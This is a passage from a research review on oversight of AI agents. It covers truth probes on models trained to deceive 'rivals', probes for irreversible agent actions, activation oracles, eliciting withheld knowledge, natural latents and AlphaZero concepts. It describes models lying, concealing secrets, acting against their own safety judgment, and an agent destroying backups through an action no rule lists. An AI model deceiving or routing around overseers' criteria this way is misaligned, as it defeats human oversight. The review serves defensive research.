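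Jayabahu compared probes trained only on ally cases with probes trained on both ally and rival cases. The table gives their AUROC for the true bit in new rival cases, at the network's last layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
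| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, but gave rivals one fixed answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that the truth was still present in most of these models, although the third column alone might suggest that it was hidden or lost. The probes trained on both had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

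Testing the probe on more ally cases wouldn't have exposed the problem. For one version of the instructions, Jayabahu had two probes that both scored perfectly on new ally cases, but on the same set of rival cases one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

An overseer's easy cases leave the same ambiguity between a direct translator and a human simulator. Jayabahu's remedy is to include labeled cases where the two differ, such as backups that an engineer has deliberately broken. The game is much easier than the backup case. Its prompt explicitly includes the bit, so the probe may only find a stored copy of it, whereas an agent has to infer that a backup is empty. Jayabahu tried versions in which the model had to infer the bit, but none of the models deceived reliably in them.

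Other tests of whether truth probes carry over to new material give mixed results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on exam questions than probes trained on exam questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes carried over poorly between tasks. The choice of layer to probe explains some of the disagreement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain facts were almost perfect from layer 4, but they classified negated facts almost exactly backwards up to layer 10 and handled negation well in the middle layers.

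How well a probe transfers also depends on the kind of falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the types together did well on all of them. Varied training cases therefore seem to matter more than many similar ones, but the overseer has to know which kinds to include.

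### Probes for risky actions in agents

Nobody appears to have published a probe trained on whether an agent's next action can be undone. A few studies come close.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes to predict whether an agent's next tool call would be low, medium or high risk. "High" covers logging in, sending messages and dangerous commands with outside or irreversible effects. They assigned the labels by keywords in the tools' names, so `getusertoken` is labeled high risk along with `deleteaccount` and `sendemail`, even though it destroys nothing. Every shell command is labeled high risk whatever it does. The labels amount to a small tool registry, and even a perfect probe would only reproduce that registry.

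On new cases from the same dataset, the probes were right 94% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 96% for Gemma 3 27B. The 94% is only eight points better than always answering "low" would have scored, because 86% of the GPT-OSS test cases were low risk. The GPT-OSS probe identified 64 of the 83 high-risk calls, a false negative rate of 23%. On a different benchmark, both probes agreed with the labels only about half the time. Some of that drop may come from the labels, since Tatsat and Shater had to use rough rules to fit the new benchmark's tools into their three classes.

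A label based on what a command does would be closer to the overseer's concept. In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash*, Sarfati trained a linear readout to predict whether a coding agent's next command would change a file that existed before the agent arrived. The readout outperformed every method based on the agent's written reasoning, including a language model acting as judge, and it worked on most calls where the agent had written no reasoning. This criterion still differs from irreversibility, because a changed file can often be recovered from version control, and deleting a cloud volume might change no local file.

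A probe can also succeed by detecting the setting instead of the action. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi report negative results for three monitoring methods on three model families. If most irreversible actions in an overseer's training data happened on live systems, a probe might learn to recognise live systems. It would then flag harmless reads there and miss a deletion in an archive. To rule this out, engineers would need pairs of cases with the same situation and different next actions.

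The broadest of these probes classify whole conversations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained them on synthetic examples and obtained a mean AUROC above 0.91 on realistic data. They performed about as well as monitors built from medium-sized language models and used far less compute. An AUROC of 0.91 would still be too low for flags sent straight to a person, because if the scores for irreversible and harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 95% of the irreversible actions also flags about 40% of the harmless ones. The paper recommends using probes as a first filter and passing whatever they flag to a check that uses more compute.

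Probes may be most useful when an agent has recognised a danger and acts anyway. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) trained probes on three models' activations while the models judged whether an action was safe, then applied the probes while the models chose what to do. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.88, using the best-performing layer for each model. Information about safety was therefore still present in the activations when the models acted against their own judgment.

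### Putting activations into words

Each probe is trained to answer one question, chosen in advance. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer free-form questions about them in English. An overseer could then ask "Does the agent expect this backup to work?" without training a new probe.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that such an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and work out its answer from that text. In the backup case, it might recover the settings that the agent had read and infer for itself that the folder was empty. The flag would be right, but it would be no evidence of what the agent expected, and a monitor with the agent's transcript could have done the same.

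Oracles also need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. One model, the verbalizer V, turns an activation z into a description in English. A second, the reconstructor R, tries to rebuild z from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

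‖z − R(V(z))‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The pair resembles de Blanc's φ and φ⁻¹, with English in place of the old model. Nothing in the formula requires the descriptions to make sense to people. To keep them readable, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text and then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style.

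The finished systems recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered this share only slightly, which suggests that the two models weren't using a hidden code. In one test, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 had to report the tool's result, but it reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on its own answer, and a separate method supported this explanation.

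The descriptions also contain many false statements, though their broad themes are more reliable than their details. For a text about Korean historical records, the system correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur over several tokens and checking them by other means. An irreversibility flag often depends on a detail, such as which folder a backup copies, so these descriptions would be better for investigating an agent than for stopping it automatically. As in de Blanc's method, the training target leaves out F. A fact that decides whether the company can recover its records might make up a tiny part of z, so the verbalizer could omit it with almost no penalty in training.

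### Knowledge that a model was trained to withhold

An agent might also have learned not to reveal what it knows. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to play Taboo, a game in which it hints at a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data. Methods that examined the model's internals recovered the word, but so did methods that used only its outputs. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle could also name the secret word of a model trained to play this game.

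Taboo is an easy case because the hints reveal the word. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) added a subtler case, a model that assumes the user is of a particular gender, tailors its answers to that, and denies knowing the user's gender. Its answers look innocent, so an investigator may have no reason to suspect a secret. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside such models to report what the first one leaves out.

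In all of these studies, the researchers knew the secret, so they could tell when a method had found it. An overseer who asks an oracle about an agent's plans has no known correct answer to compare with the oracle's.

### Losses that nobody labeled

A probe may not recognise a kind of loss that was missing from its training data. Suppose a network has a separate on-off feature for each way of losing a file, and all of these features are off for harmless actions. Engineers train a probe on several kinds of loss, such as deletion and overwriting, but include no case of a destroyed encryption key. The feature for destroyed keys is off in every training case, so a penalty on large weights sets its weight to zero. The probe then gives destroying a key the same score as a harmless action, however many deletions the engineers label.

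Now suppose that the network also has a feature for "nobody can read the contents afterwards", which is on for every kind of loss, including destroyed keys. Let s be the score that training gives to a labeled loss, measured from the score of a harmless action. If the shared feature has weight v, each specific feature has weight s − v. The penalty favours the v that minimises k(s − v)² + v², which is

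v = s × k/(k + 1).

A destroyed key activates the shared feature, so it gets this score, which is half of s if the engineers labeled one kind of loss and about 91% of s if they labeled ten. Varied examples help a great deal, but only if the network already has a concept that covers both the labeled and unlabeled cases.

The experiments with Alice and Bob, the vault and the secret words all looked for things the researchers could already name and label. They show that a probe can often find a concept that the network and the overseer share, even when the network's output is wrong. None tested a concept whose boundaries differ between the two. Researchers could start by training a probe on deletions and overwriting, then trying it on destroyed keys and expired recovery periods. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the network might not represent the loss of data at all, or might represent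 it in a form that a linear probe can't find. Farquhar and colleagues note that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows. Researchers could label each case by trying to restore the data, but the labels would record what happened, which may differ from what the agent expected.

If the network relies on a concept that people have no word for, they can't label examples of it. Natural language autoencoders don't need labels, but their reconstructor can't recover 20 to 40% of the variation in the activations. That portion includes whatever the English descriptions fail to capture, and nothing marks which part of it matters.

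## Natural latents: when translation between two models is guaranteed

A probe can find a concept only if the agent's network represents it, and the probing experiments don't explain why a network would have any of the overseer's concepts. It may not have them, because two models can make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe and still explain those observations in completely different ways, an argument popularised by the philosopher W. V. Quine. An agent could predict every folder listing and bank statement as well as its overseer does, yet have nothing in its world model that corresponds to a file or a payment.

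Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite Quine's problem but point out that people translate successfully all the time. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask what property of a concept would guarantee its translation.

### Mediation and redundancy

The setup has two agents, each with a probabilistic model of the same world. The agents agree on how to divide some of their observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, which might come from different places or different times. Both models predict these observations identically, but each may explain them with its own latent variables.

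A latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂ if X₁ doesn't help predict X₂ once the latent's value is known. The standard example is a die with an unknown bias. Early rolls help predict later ones because they give information about the bias, but they don't help someone who already knows it.

A latent variable is redundant if each of X₁ and X₂ is enough on its own to work out the variable's value. In a photograph of a bicycle, for example, any small patch of the frame shows the bicycle's colour.

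Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Temperature is redundant because it can be measured from any fair-sized region of the gas. It also mediates, because someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in a distant region.

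Whether a latent is natural depends on the choice of X₁ and X₂. A single roll gives little information about a die's bias, so the bias isn't redundant over single rolls. But 500 rolls give a good estimate, and the bias is approximately natural over two batches of 500. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either X₁ or X₂ alone and accounts for all the dependence between them.

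### The two theorems

Let A be a latent variable in the overseer's model and B the latent variables in the agent's. By the first theorem, if B mediates between X₁ and X₂ and A is redundant over them, then B determines A.

The argument is short in the exact case. Because A is redundant, there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

For any fixed value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But they always agree, and two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Each value of B therefore allows only one value of A, so A = φ(B) for some function φ. This φ translates from the agent's model to the overseer's, the direction a flagging criterion requires.

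The second theorem is that only natural latents carry this guarantee. Suppose the overseer wants A to be a function of the agent's latent variable B, whatever B is, as long as B mediates. One possible agent stores a copy of X₁ as B. This copy mediates because, once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. X₁ alone must therefore determine A. Another agent might store a copy of X₂ instead, so X₂ alone must also determine A. This makes A redundant. The theorem also assumes that A mediates, so A is natural.

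Both results are robust to small errors. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The more common side in the first batch is only approximately redundant, because the other side is sometimes more common in the second.

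Someone who knows only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first winner, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the winner is in real doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That covers 6% of the range, and the uncertainty there is about one bit, which gives a rough average of 0.06 bits.

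The theorem's bound is the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy, so someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

### What the guarantee leaves open

A bound of 0.12 bits may be useless for rare events, because it limits the average error and an overseer cares about a few unusual cases. The following calculation is not in the paper. If 1% of an agent's actions are irreversible, someone who knows nothing else about a particular action has only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether it is irreversible. A bound of 0.12 bits would then hold even if the agent's latent variables contained no information about which actions were irreversible.

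The theorems also don't limit how complicated φ can be. For the agent that only stores X₁, φ has to contain the entire procedure for recognising the concept in raw data. De Blanc's method has the opposite weakness, since it always produces a map but can't ensure that the map is right. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still face the hard task of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

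The theorem also assumes that both models predict X₁ and X₂ identically. Extra evidence alone does not necessarily violate this assumption. The agent that expected an empty backup had read the backup program's settings, and an engineer who read the same settings would probably expect the same. But if the agent has learned from millions of logs that a certain harmless-looking message often precedes a disk failure, it will predict tomorrow's restore better than an engineer who reads the same log, and the theorem no longer applies. The paper's error bounds allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but the theorem still requires the two models' predictions to match exactly.

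The models may disagree about other observations, so an overseer could choose X₁ and X₂ that both models predict equally well. These are likely to be the familiar cases, where the overseer needs the least help. Redundancy also means that an overseer who sees X₁ can work out A without asking the agent, so a human simulator would give the same answer as a direct translator. The guarantee is more useful if X₁ and X₂ are things the overseer could check but hasn't, such as the results of restore attempts that nobody has run.

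The agent's latent variables must also account for everything that connects X₁ and X₂. In a language model, all the information retained from earlier text reaches later predictions through stored activations. If the predictions were right, the full set of activations would probably meet this requirement, but the single row that a linear probe reads might not.

### Files, money and irreversibility

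Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss flagging criteria, so what follows is an informal application of their conditions.

The contents of a file are approximately a natural latent. Let X₁ be what a program displays when it opens the file on Monday and X₂ what it displays on Tuesday. If nobody edits the file in between, either display reveals the contents, and someone who already knows the contents learns almost nothing more about X₂ from X₁.

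Whether the file still exists is usually redundant too, because the folder listing and an attempt to open the file give the same answer. They disagree if somebody has destroyed the encryption key, so redundancy fails in the case that the overseer's concept of deletion left undecided. The average error would barely reflect this failure. If the two observations disagree in one case in a thousand and otherwise determine whether the file exists, the redundancy error is only about 0.01 bits.

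Money is easier to translate between models because people have deliberately made payments redundant. The payer's bank and the recipient's bank both record a transfer, partly so that either side can prove it happened. A signed contract is redundant in a similar way if each party keeps a copy. "Payment" and "commitment" might therefore both translate well, but we can't use the theorems to determine which of them the overseer meant by "sending money". An expired option leaves no such record of a loss, so somebody has to compare the option's price with the market price to discover that the company lost anything.

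"Irreversible" is the hardest of the three. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples seems promising at first. In some randomly changing systems, one component almost never changes over a long period while everything else gets thoroughly mixed. That component is approximately a natural latent between the system's states at the start and end of the period. The permanent loss of a file behaves like this once every copy is gone, because the loss can be determined from the complete state of the system on any later day.

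During the seven-day recovery period of a soft delete, however, the outcome still depends on whether somebody restores the file. The loss becomes redundant only after that period, when it is too late to ask. An overseer could partly avoid this problem by applying the criterion to the state the agent predicts for a month later.

Even then, irreversibility depends on what would happen if somebody tried to restore the file. If nobody tries, the customer may see no difference between a volume that the hosting company's staff could recover and one that they could not. As with ELK, a question about a specific restore test would fit better than the word "irreversible".

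### Learning from an overseer who is mistaken

Wentworth and Lorell's two agents predict the chosen observations equally well. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) considers a different case, in which people misjudge what an AI has done. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but people watching on video sometimes gave it good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball. Engineers who knew that the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball could attribute the good rating to grasping rather than to what the hand actually did.

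To formalise this, Lang and Forré describe the AI's behaviour by features, which are high-level properties that the overseer cares about. For a course of action t, let a(t) list how strongly each feature is really present. For what the overseer sees, s, let b(s) list how strongly the overseer believes each feature to be present. If r lists the value that the overseer places on each feature, then

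true value = a(t) · r and rating = b(s) · r,

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Engineers have the ratings and want the true values.

One of the paper's examples is code review. Suppose a reviewer values working code at 2 and a security flaw at −5 (these numbers are assumed). A program works but has a flaw that the reviewer misses, so it gets a rating of 2. If the reviewer never notices a flaw in any program, no rating depends on the −5, and engineers could wrongly infer that flaws are good. If the reviewer does notice the flaw in another working program, that program's rating is 2 − 5 = −3, which reveals the −5. Engineers who know that the reviewer missed the flaw in the first program can then correct its rating from 2 to −3.

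Lang and Forré proved more generally that the ratings determine the true values if every a(t) is a weighted sum of some of the b(s), even when many of the beliefs are false. For a flagging criterion, this suggests that the overseer needs to recognise some destroyed keys, but not every one.

In practice, nobody can write down a person's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré therefore replace them with the features of another model, â(t) and b̂(s). A linear ontology translation is a fixed matrix Ψ that converts the model's features into the overseer's:

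Ψ â(t) = a(t) for every t.

It respects the overseer's beliefs if it also satisfies

Ψ b̂(s) = b(s) for every s.

The second condition requires the substitute to share the overseer's mistakes. If the reviewer misses a flaw, Ψ b̂(s) must also indicate that there is no flaw.

Engineers can compute the values without finding Ψ. They look for weights r̂ that make b̂(s) · r̂ match every rating, then use the same weights to compute â(t) · r̂. Lang and Forré proved that this gives the true values if a suitable Ψ exists and every â(t) is a weighted sum of some of the b̂(s).

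They propose taking â from the internal representations of a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. As evidence that a linear Ψ might exist, they cite sparse autoencoders, which use a roughly linear step to convert a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. This supports the idea that many human concepts have simple counterparts in such networks, but not that one matrix translates all of them exactly.

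Finding b̂ is the most speculative part. If the overseer's mistakes come only from missing information, engineers could show the same network only what the overseer saw. Otherwise, they might instruct it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version from its training. Lang and Forré are unsure whether such an instruction would change the network's internal representations as well as its output. The probing experiments give reason for doubt, because networks often kept the right answer in their activations while giving a wrong one. This is useful for probing, but here it would violate the second condition.

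The backup case shows the proposal's appeal and a gap in it. During training, the network's only input is the green light, so its prediction should match the overseer's belief that the company can recover the records. The fitted weights link the "recoverable" feature to the verdict "no need to ask". When engineers later add the backup program's settings to the input, that feature changes and so does the verdict. But the network may also have a feature for what a person would believe, and the weights could use that one instead, which would produce a human simulator. Once the settings are included, the two features differ, so the true features are no longer weighted sums of the believed ones, and the proof doesn't apply.

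The proofs also assume that the overseer's values are linear in the features and that the ratings are exact. Lang and Forré leave an approximate version to future work, and the paper contains no experiments.

### Whether networks converge

Both papers would be more useful if different learners tended to arrive at the same concepts. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from text and others from images. Wentworth and Lorell cite that work as evidence that concepts converge. They also make Wentworth's earlier argument about networks with limited capacity more precise. They argue that a natural latent contains only the information that every mediator must contain, so a system with a narrow channel for its predictions would tend to represent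 it.

The usual test takes captioned pictures, finds each item's nearest neighbours in an image network and in a language model, and measures how much the two lists overlap. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) repeated this test on much larger collections. With 1,024 items, an image network and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million, they shared 0.8%, while pairs of networks of the same kind still shared about 35 to 62%. For example, the image network might match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model might match it with another of the same make. The two agreed on broad categories at every scale. More capable language models no longer came much closer to image networks.

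Natural latents could explain some of this gap. A picture and a short caption both show that the subject is a car, but only the picture shows its pose, so pose isn't redundant across the two. But missing detail can't be the whole explanation, because the gap stopped shrinking once captions reached 100 to 250 words.

Much of the disagreement in this research is about measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall layout, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) showed that networks also converge on a larger-scale pattern of which items are linked, but much less on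 the exact distances between items.

Even the comparison with untrained networks gives conflicting results. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) uses a different measure and finds almost no similarity before training. It also acknowledges that most of the language models it compares learned from overlapping collections of web text.

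The experiment most relevant to flagging criteria involved world models used for planning. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained several models to predict the results of actions in five simulated tasks. The models had the same predictor design but received images through different vision networks. Most became more alike during training, but one that used ResNet, an older type of vision network, did not.

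Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small adapters between them, which in effect learned a translation. One combination, of models based on the vision networks DINOv2 and SigLIP, succeeded in 90% of runs in a simple maze and 62% in a harder task with a wall, compared with 100% and about 90% for the complete models. When the first three layers came from a weaker model, success in the wall task fell to between 0 and 2%. Li and colleagues say this is because an adapter can't supply information that those layers left out.

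Agreement on broad categories may not be enough for an overseer, whose criterion has to separate "the file is hidden" from "the file is gone" even though the two are close in meaning. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that language models agree strongly on how sentences are arranged overall but less on which sentences are closest to a given one. It warns that agreement on ordinary text may not hold when sentences differ only by a small, controlled change in meaning.

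Strong convergence would still make it easier to apply methods developed on one model to others, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of networks. An overseer might be able to keep using a probe after a supplier replaced the underlying model. But these comparisons are between networks, not between a network and a human overseer. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two networks could converge on the same distinction even if people had no adequate description of it.

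## AlphaZero's chess concepts: ideas in a machine that players had no words for

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It never trained on human games, so it could not have copied its concepts from people. A 2022 study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its network. The study relied mainly on probes, which can find only concepts that researchers already know how to label.

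In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and human players did not. They then tried to teach some of these concepts to four of the world's best players.

### Extracting concepts that nobody has named

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through ways the game might continue. The search yields one preferred continuation and many inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that it corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations t moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same depth in an inferior one. The method looks for the v that minimises

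‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries. Keeping this sum small sets most entries to zero and so removes irrelevant information. (As printed, the conditions also allow v = 0, so a working version needs some minimum gap between the two sides.) If the concept is something AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way.

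Nobody has to name the concept, because AlphaZero itself ranks the continuations. But most of the resulting vectors are useless or fit only one position, so the researchers applied two filters.

The first criterion was whether another network could learn the concept. For each v, the researchers collected more positions, which they called prototypes, that satisfied the same kind of inequality. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it on some of the prototypes, tested it on the rest, and compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

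The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and derived a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reproduced its vector more accurately than the human directions did, no matter how many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

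The novelty score measures whether an idea shows up in the moves people play, which is only a proxy for whether they know it. The difference between the two sets of games was also modest. In one of the two layers the researchers searched, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and the human games covered 7,857, about 5% fewer.

### Four grandmasters

The four participants were current or former world champions. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

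| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but it must be at least about 0.3, given this mix of rises, ties and falls and a net gain of eleven puzzles. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors from zero.

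The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero games. The participants may simply have learned to look for strange moves, although Schut and colleagues think this is less likely for players who routinely search for non-obvious ideas. They present the result as a proof of concept.

One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board and let a black pawn chase it back to that same square. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, although the detour seems to achieve nothing. In AlphaZero's planned continuation, White then gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White would be losing after that exchange if the pawn were still on its original square.

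Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining them in this way was new. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, and called the idea "useful" but "not natural". Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions of the concepts may miss part of the meaning. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, the players struggled to learn concepts that conflicted heavily with accepted principles.

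### A listed harm by an unlisted route

Suppose a coach requires a chess program to ask before it gives up its queen. The program makes a bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice, and it doesn't ask because the rule doesn't mention bishops. Four moves later it is about to give up the queen, and the rule applies. The coach can still refuse, but nobody can take back the earlier moves, which the program chose to set up the sacrifice. A rule that named the idea behind the bishop move could have stopped the plan there, but the coach would have needed to know the idea to write it.

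An office agent could cause a loss in a similar way. Suppose a backup program keeps the last 30 versions of each file and counts every move between folders as a new version. The agent finds a pattern of moving files that cuts storage costs, and after 30 moves every earlier version of the accounts is gone. The overseer's list of irreversible actions includes deleting, overwriting and destroying keys, but the agent only moved files, and the backup program discarded the old versions. This problem is easy to describe once somebody notices it, whereas an idea like AlphaZero's might be hard to describe even after somebody has noticed it.

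A criterion about results, such as whether people can still open the March version of the accounts, applies whatever method the agent uses. It helps when people lack a concept for the method, but not when they lack one for the harm.

Asking the agent to explain its plan may not reveal the route. *Foundational Challenges* warns that a verbal explanation may replace a model's concept with the closest human one. "Improving the position of the bishop" would fairly describe AlphaZero's move and give the coach no reason to object.

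### Enlarging the overseer's vocabulary

A translation map keeps the overseer's set of descriptions H fixed and fits the agent's states into it. The grandmaster study instead added to what people could describe. If an overseer learns a concept c, H grows into a larger set H⁺ whose descriptions also record whether c is present. The overseer can then write a new criterion for H⁺, but has to decide whether c requires approval, because the old criterion doesn't settle that.

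First, somebody has to notice that a concept is missing. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a warning sign. People who believe the earth is flat expect that moving closer to the North Pole takes them further from the South Pole. Yet a diver who descends towards the earth's centre gets closer to both, which makes no sense without the concept of depth. To apply the idea to a network, take two human concepts a and b and a direction d that the network uses. Let s measure how similar two of them are, from −1 to 1, with more weight on differences that affect the task. The warning sign appears when

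s(a, b) and s(a, d) × s(b, d) have opposite signs.

In the example, the two distances oppose each other, so s(a, b) is negative. Depth opposes both, so the product is positive.

Parisini and colleagues tested this by leaving a known concept out of two models, one that detected sarcasm in headlines and one that told gulls from terns. The warning score was higher when the concept was missing, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). The test can detect a missing concept only if it puts two known ones in conflict.

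Next, the overseer has to learn the concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that models teach people through conversation, with examples and quizzes, and that researchers then test whether the person can predict how the model will classify new cases. An overseer who passed this test for the concept c could apply a criterion that mentions c.

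Overseers who learn the concept also have to pass it on to their replacements. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, studied how a strategy found by a machine passed through successive generations of human players. The strategy lasted to the final generation in nine of the 15 populations that had started with machine players. Only one of 15 all-human populations found it. On a larger scale, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human Go players improved by adopting moves from superhuman programs.

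Some concepts may be impossible to teach to people. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls a model's concept alien if people can't understand it even with effort and a good explanation. It argues that interpretability research rests on the conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to a model's behaviour. The grandmaster study can't test this conjecture, because its first filter discarded any concept that a weaker network failed to learn.

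### New words for language models

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and models need new words for the concepts they don't share. A good word leaves out most of the detail in a network's calculations but is still specific enough to be informative. An unfamiliar word also reminds researchers that a model's version of "sentiment" may differ from theirs. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in ordinary English might always be possible, but point out that short words are easier to combine, as in "houseboat". This advantage is small for a flagging criterion, because an overseer can put a whole paragraph on the list, provided somebody knows what to describe.

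Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers to train only the row of numbers that represents it. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves as before whenever the word is absent. In one trial, they asked Gemma, a small open model from Google, to guess a number from 1 to 9. It chose 5 or 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a random target. Adding a word trained to mean "diverse" made the guesses much more varied.

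The researchers trained another word to capture which answers Gemma rated as good, using the answers it scored highest and lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word, Gemma refused, which fits the low scores it often gave to refusals. The word had a weak effect overall, with average scores of 3.8 for "extremely" and 3.2 for "extremely not" on a five-point scale.

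In a larger study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as short, flattering or wrong answers. On average, a word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples, though the word for long answers closed only 36%. They then asked Gemma what each word meant and had a stronger model summarise its replies. Replacing the words with these summaries closed 83% of the gap.

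Some of Gemma's one-word synonyms made no sense to people. For example, it suggested "lack" for a word that meant "single-sentence". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to four. An overseer who let a model help write its own criteria could therefore approve a sentence that the model interprets differently. It would be safer to test how the model acts on the sentence than to rely on reading it.

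Most of these words were for teaching human concepts to a model. The clearest machine concept was "likely", which described an answer that Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. A person could hardly judge this by reading the answer. The trained word produced likely answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

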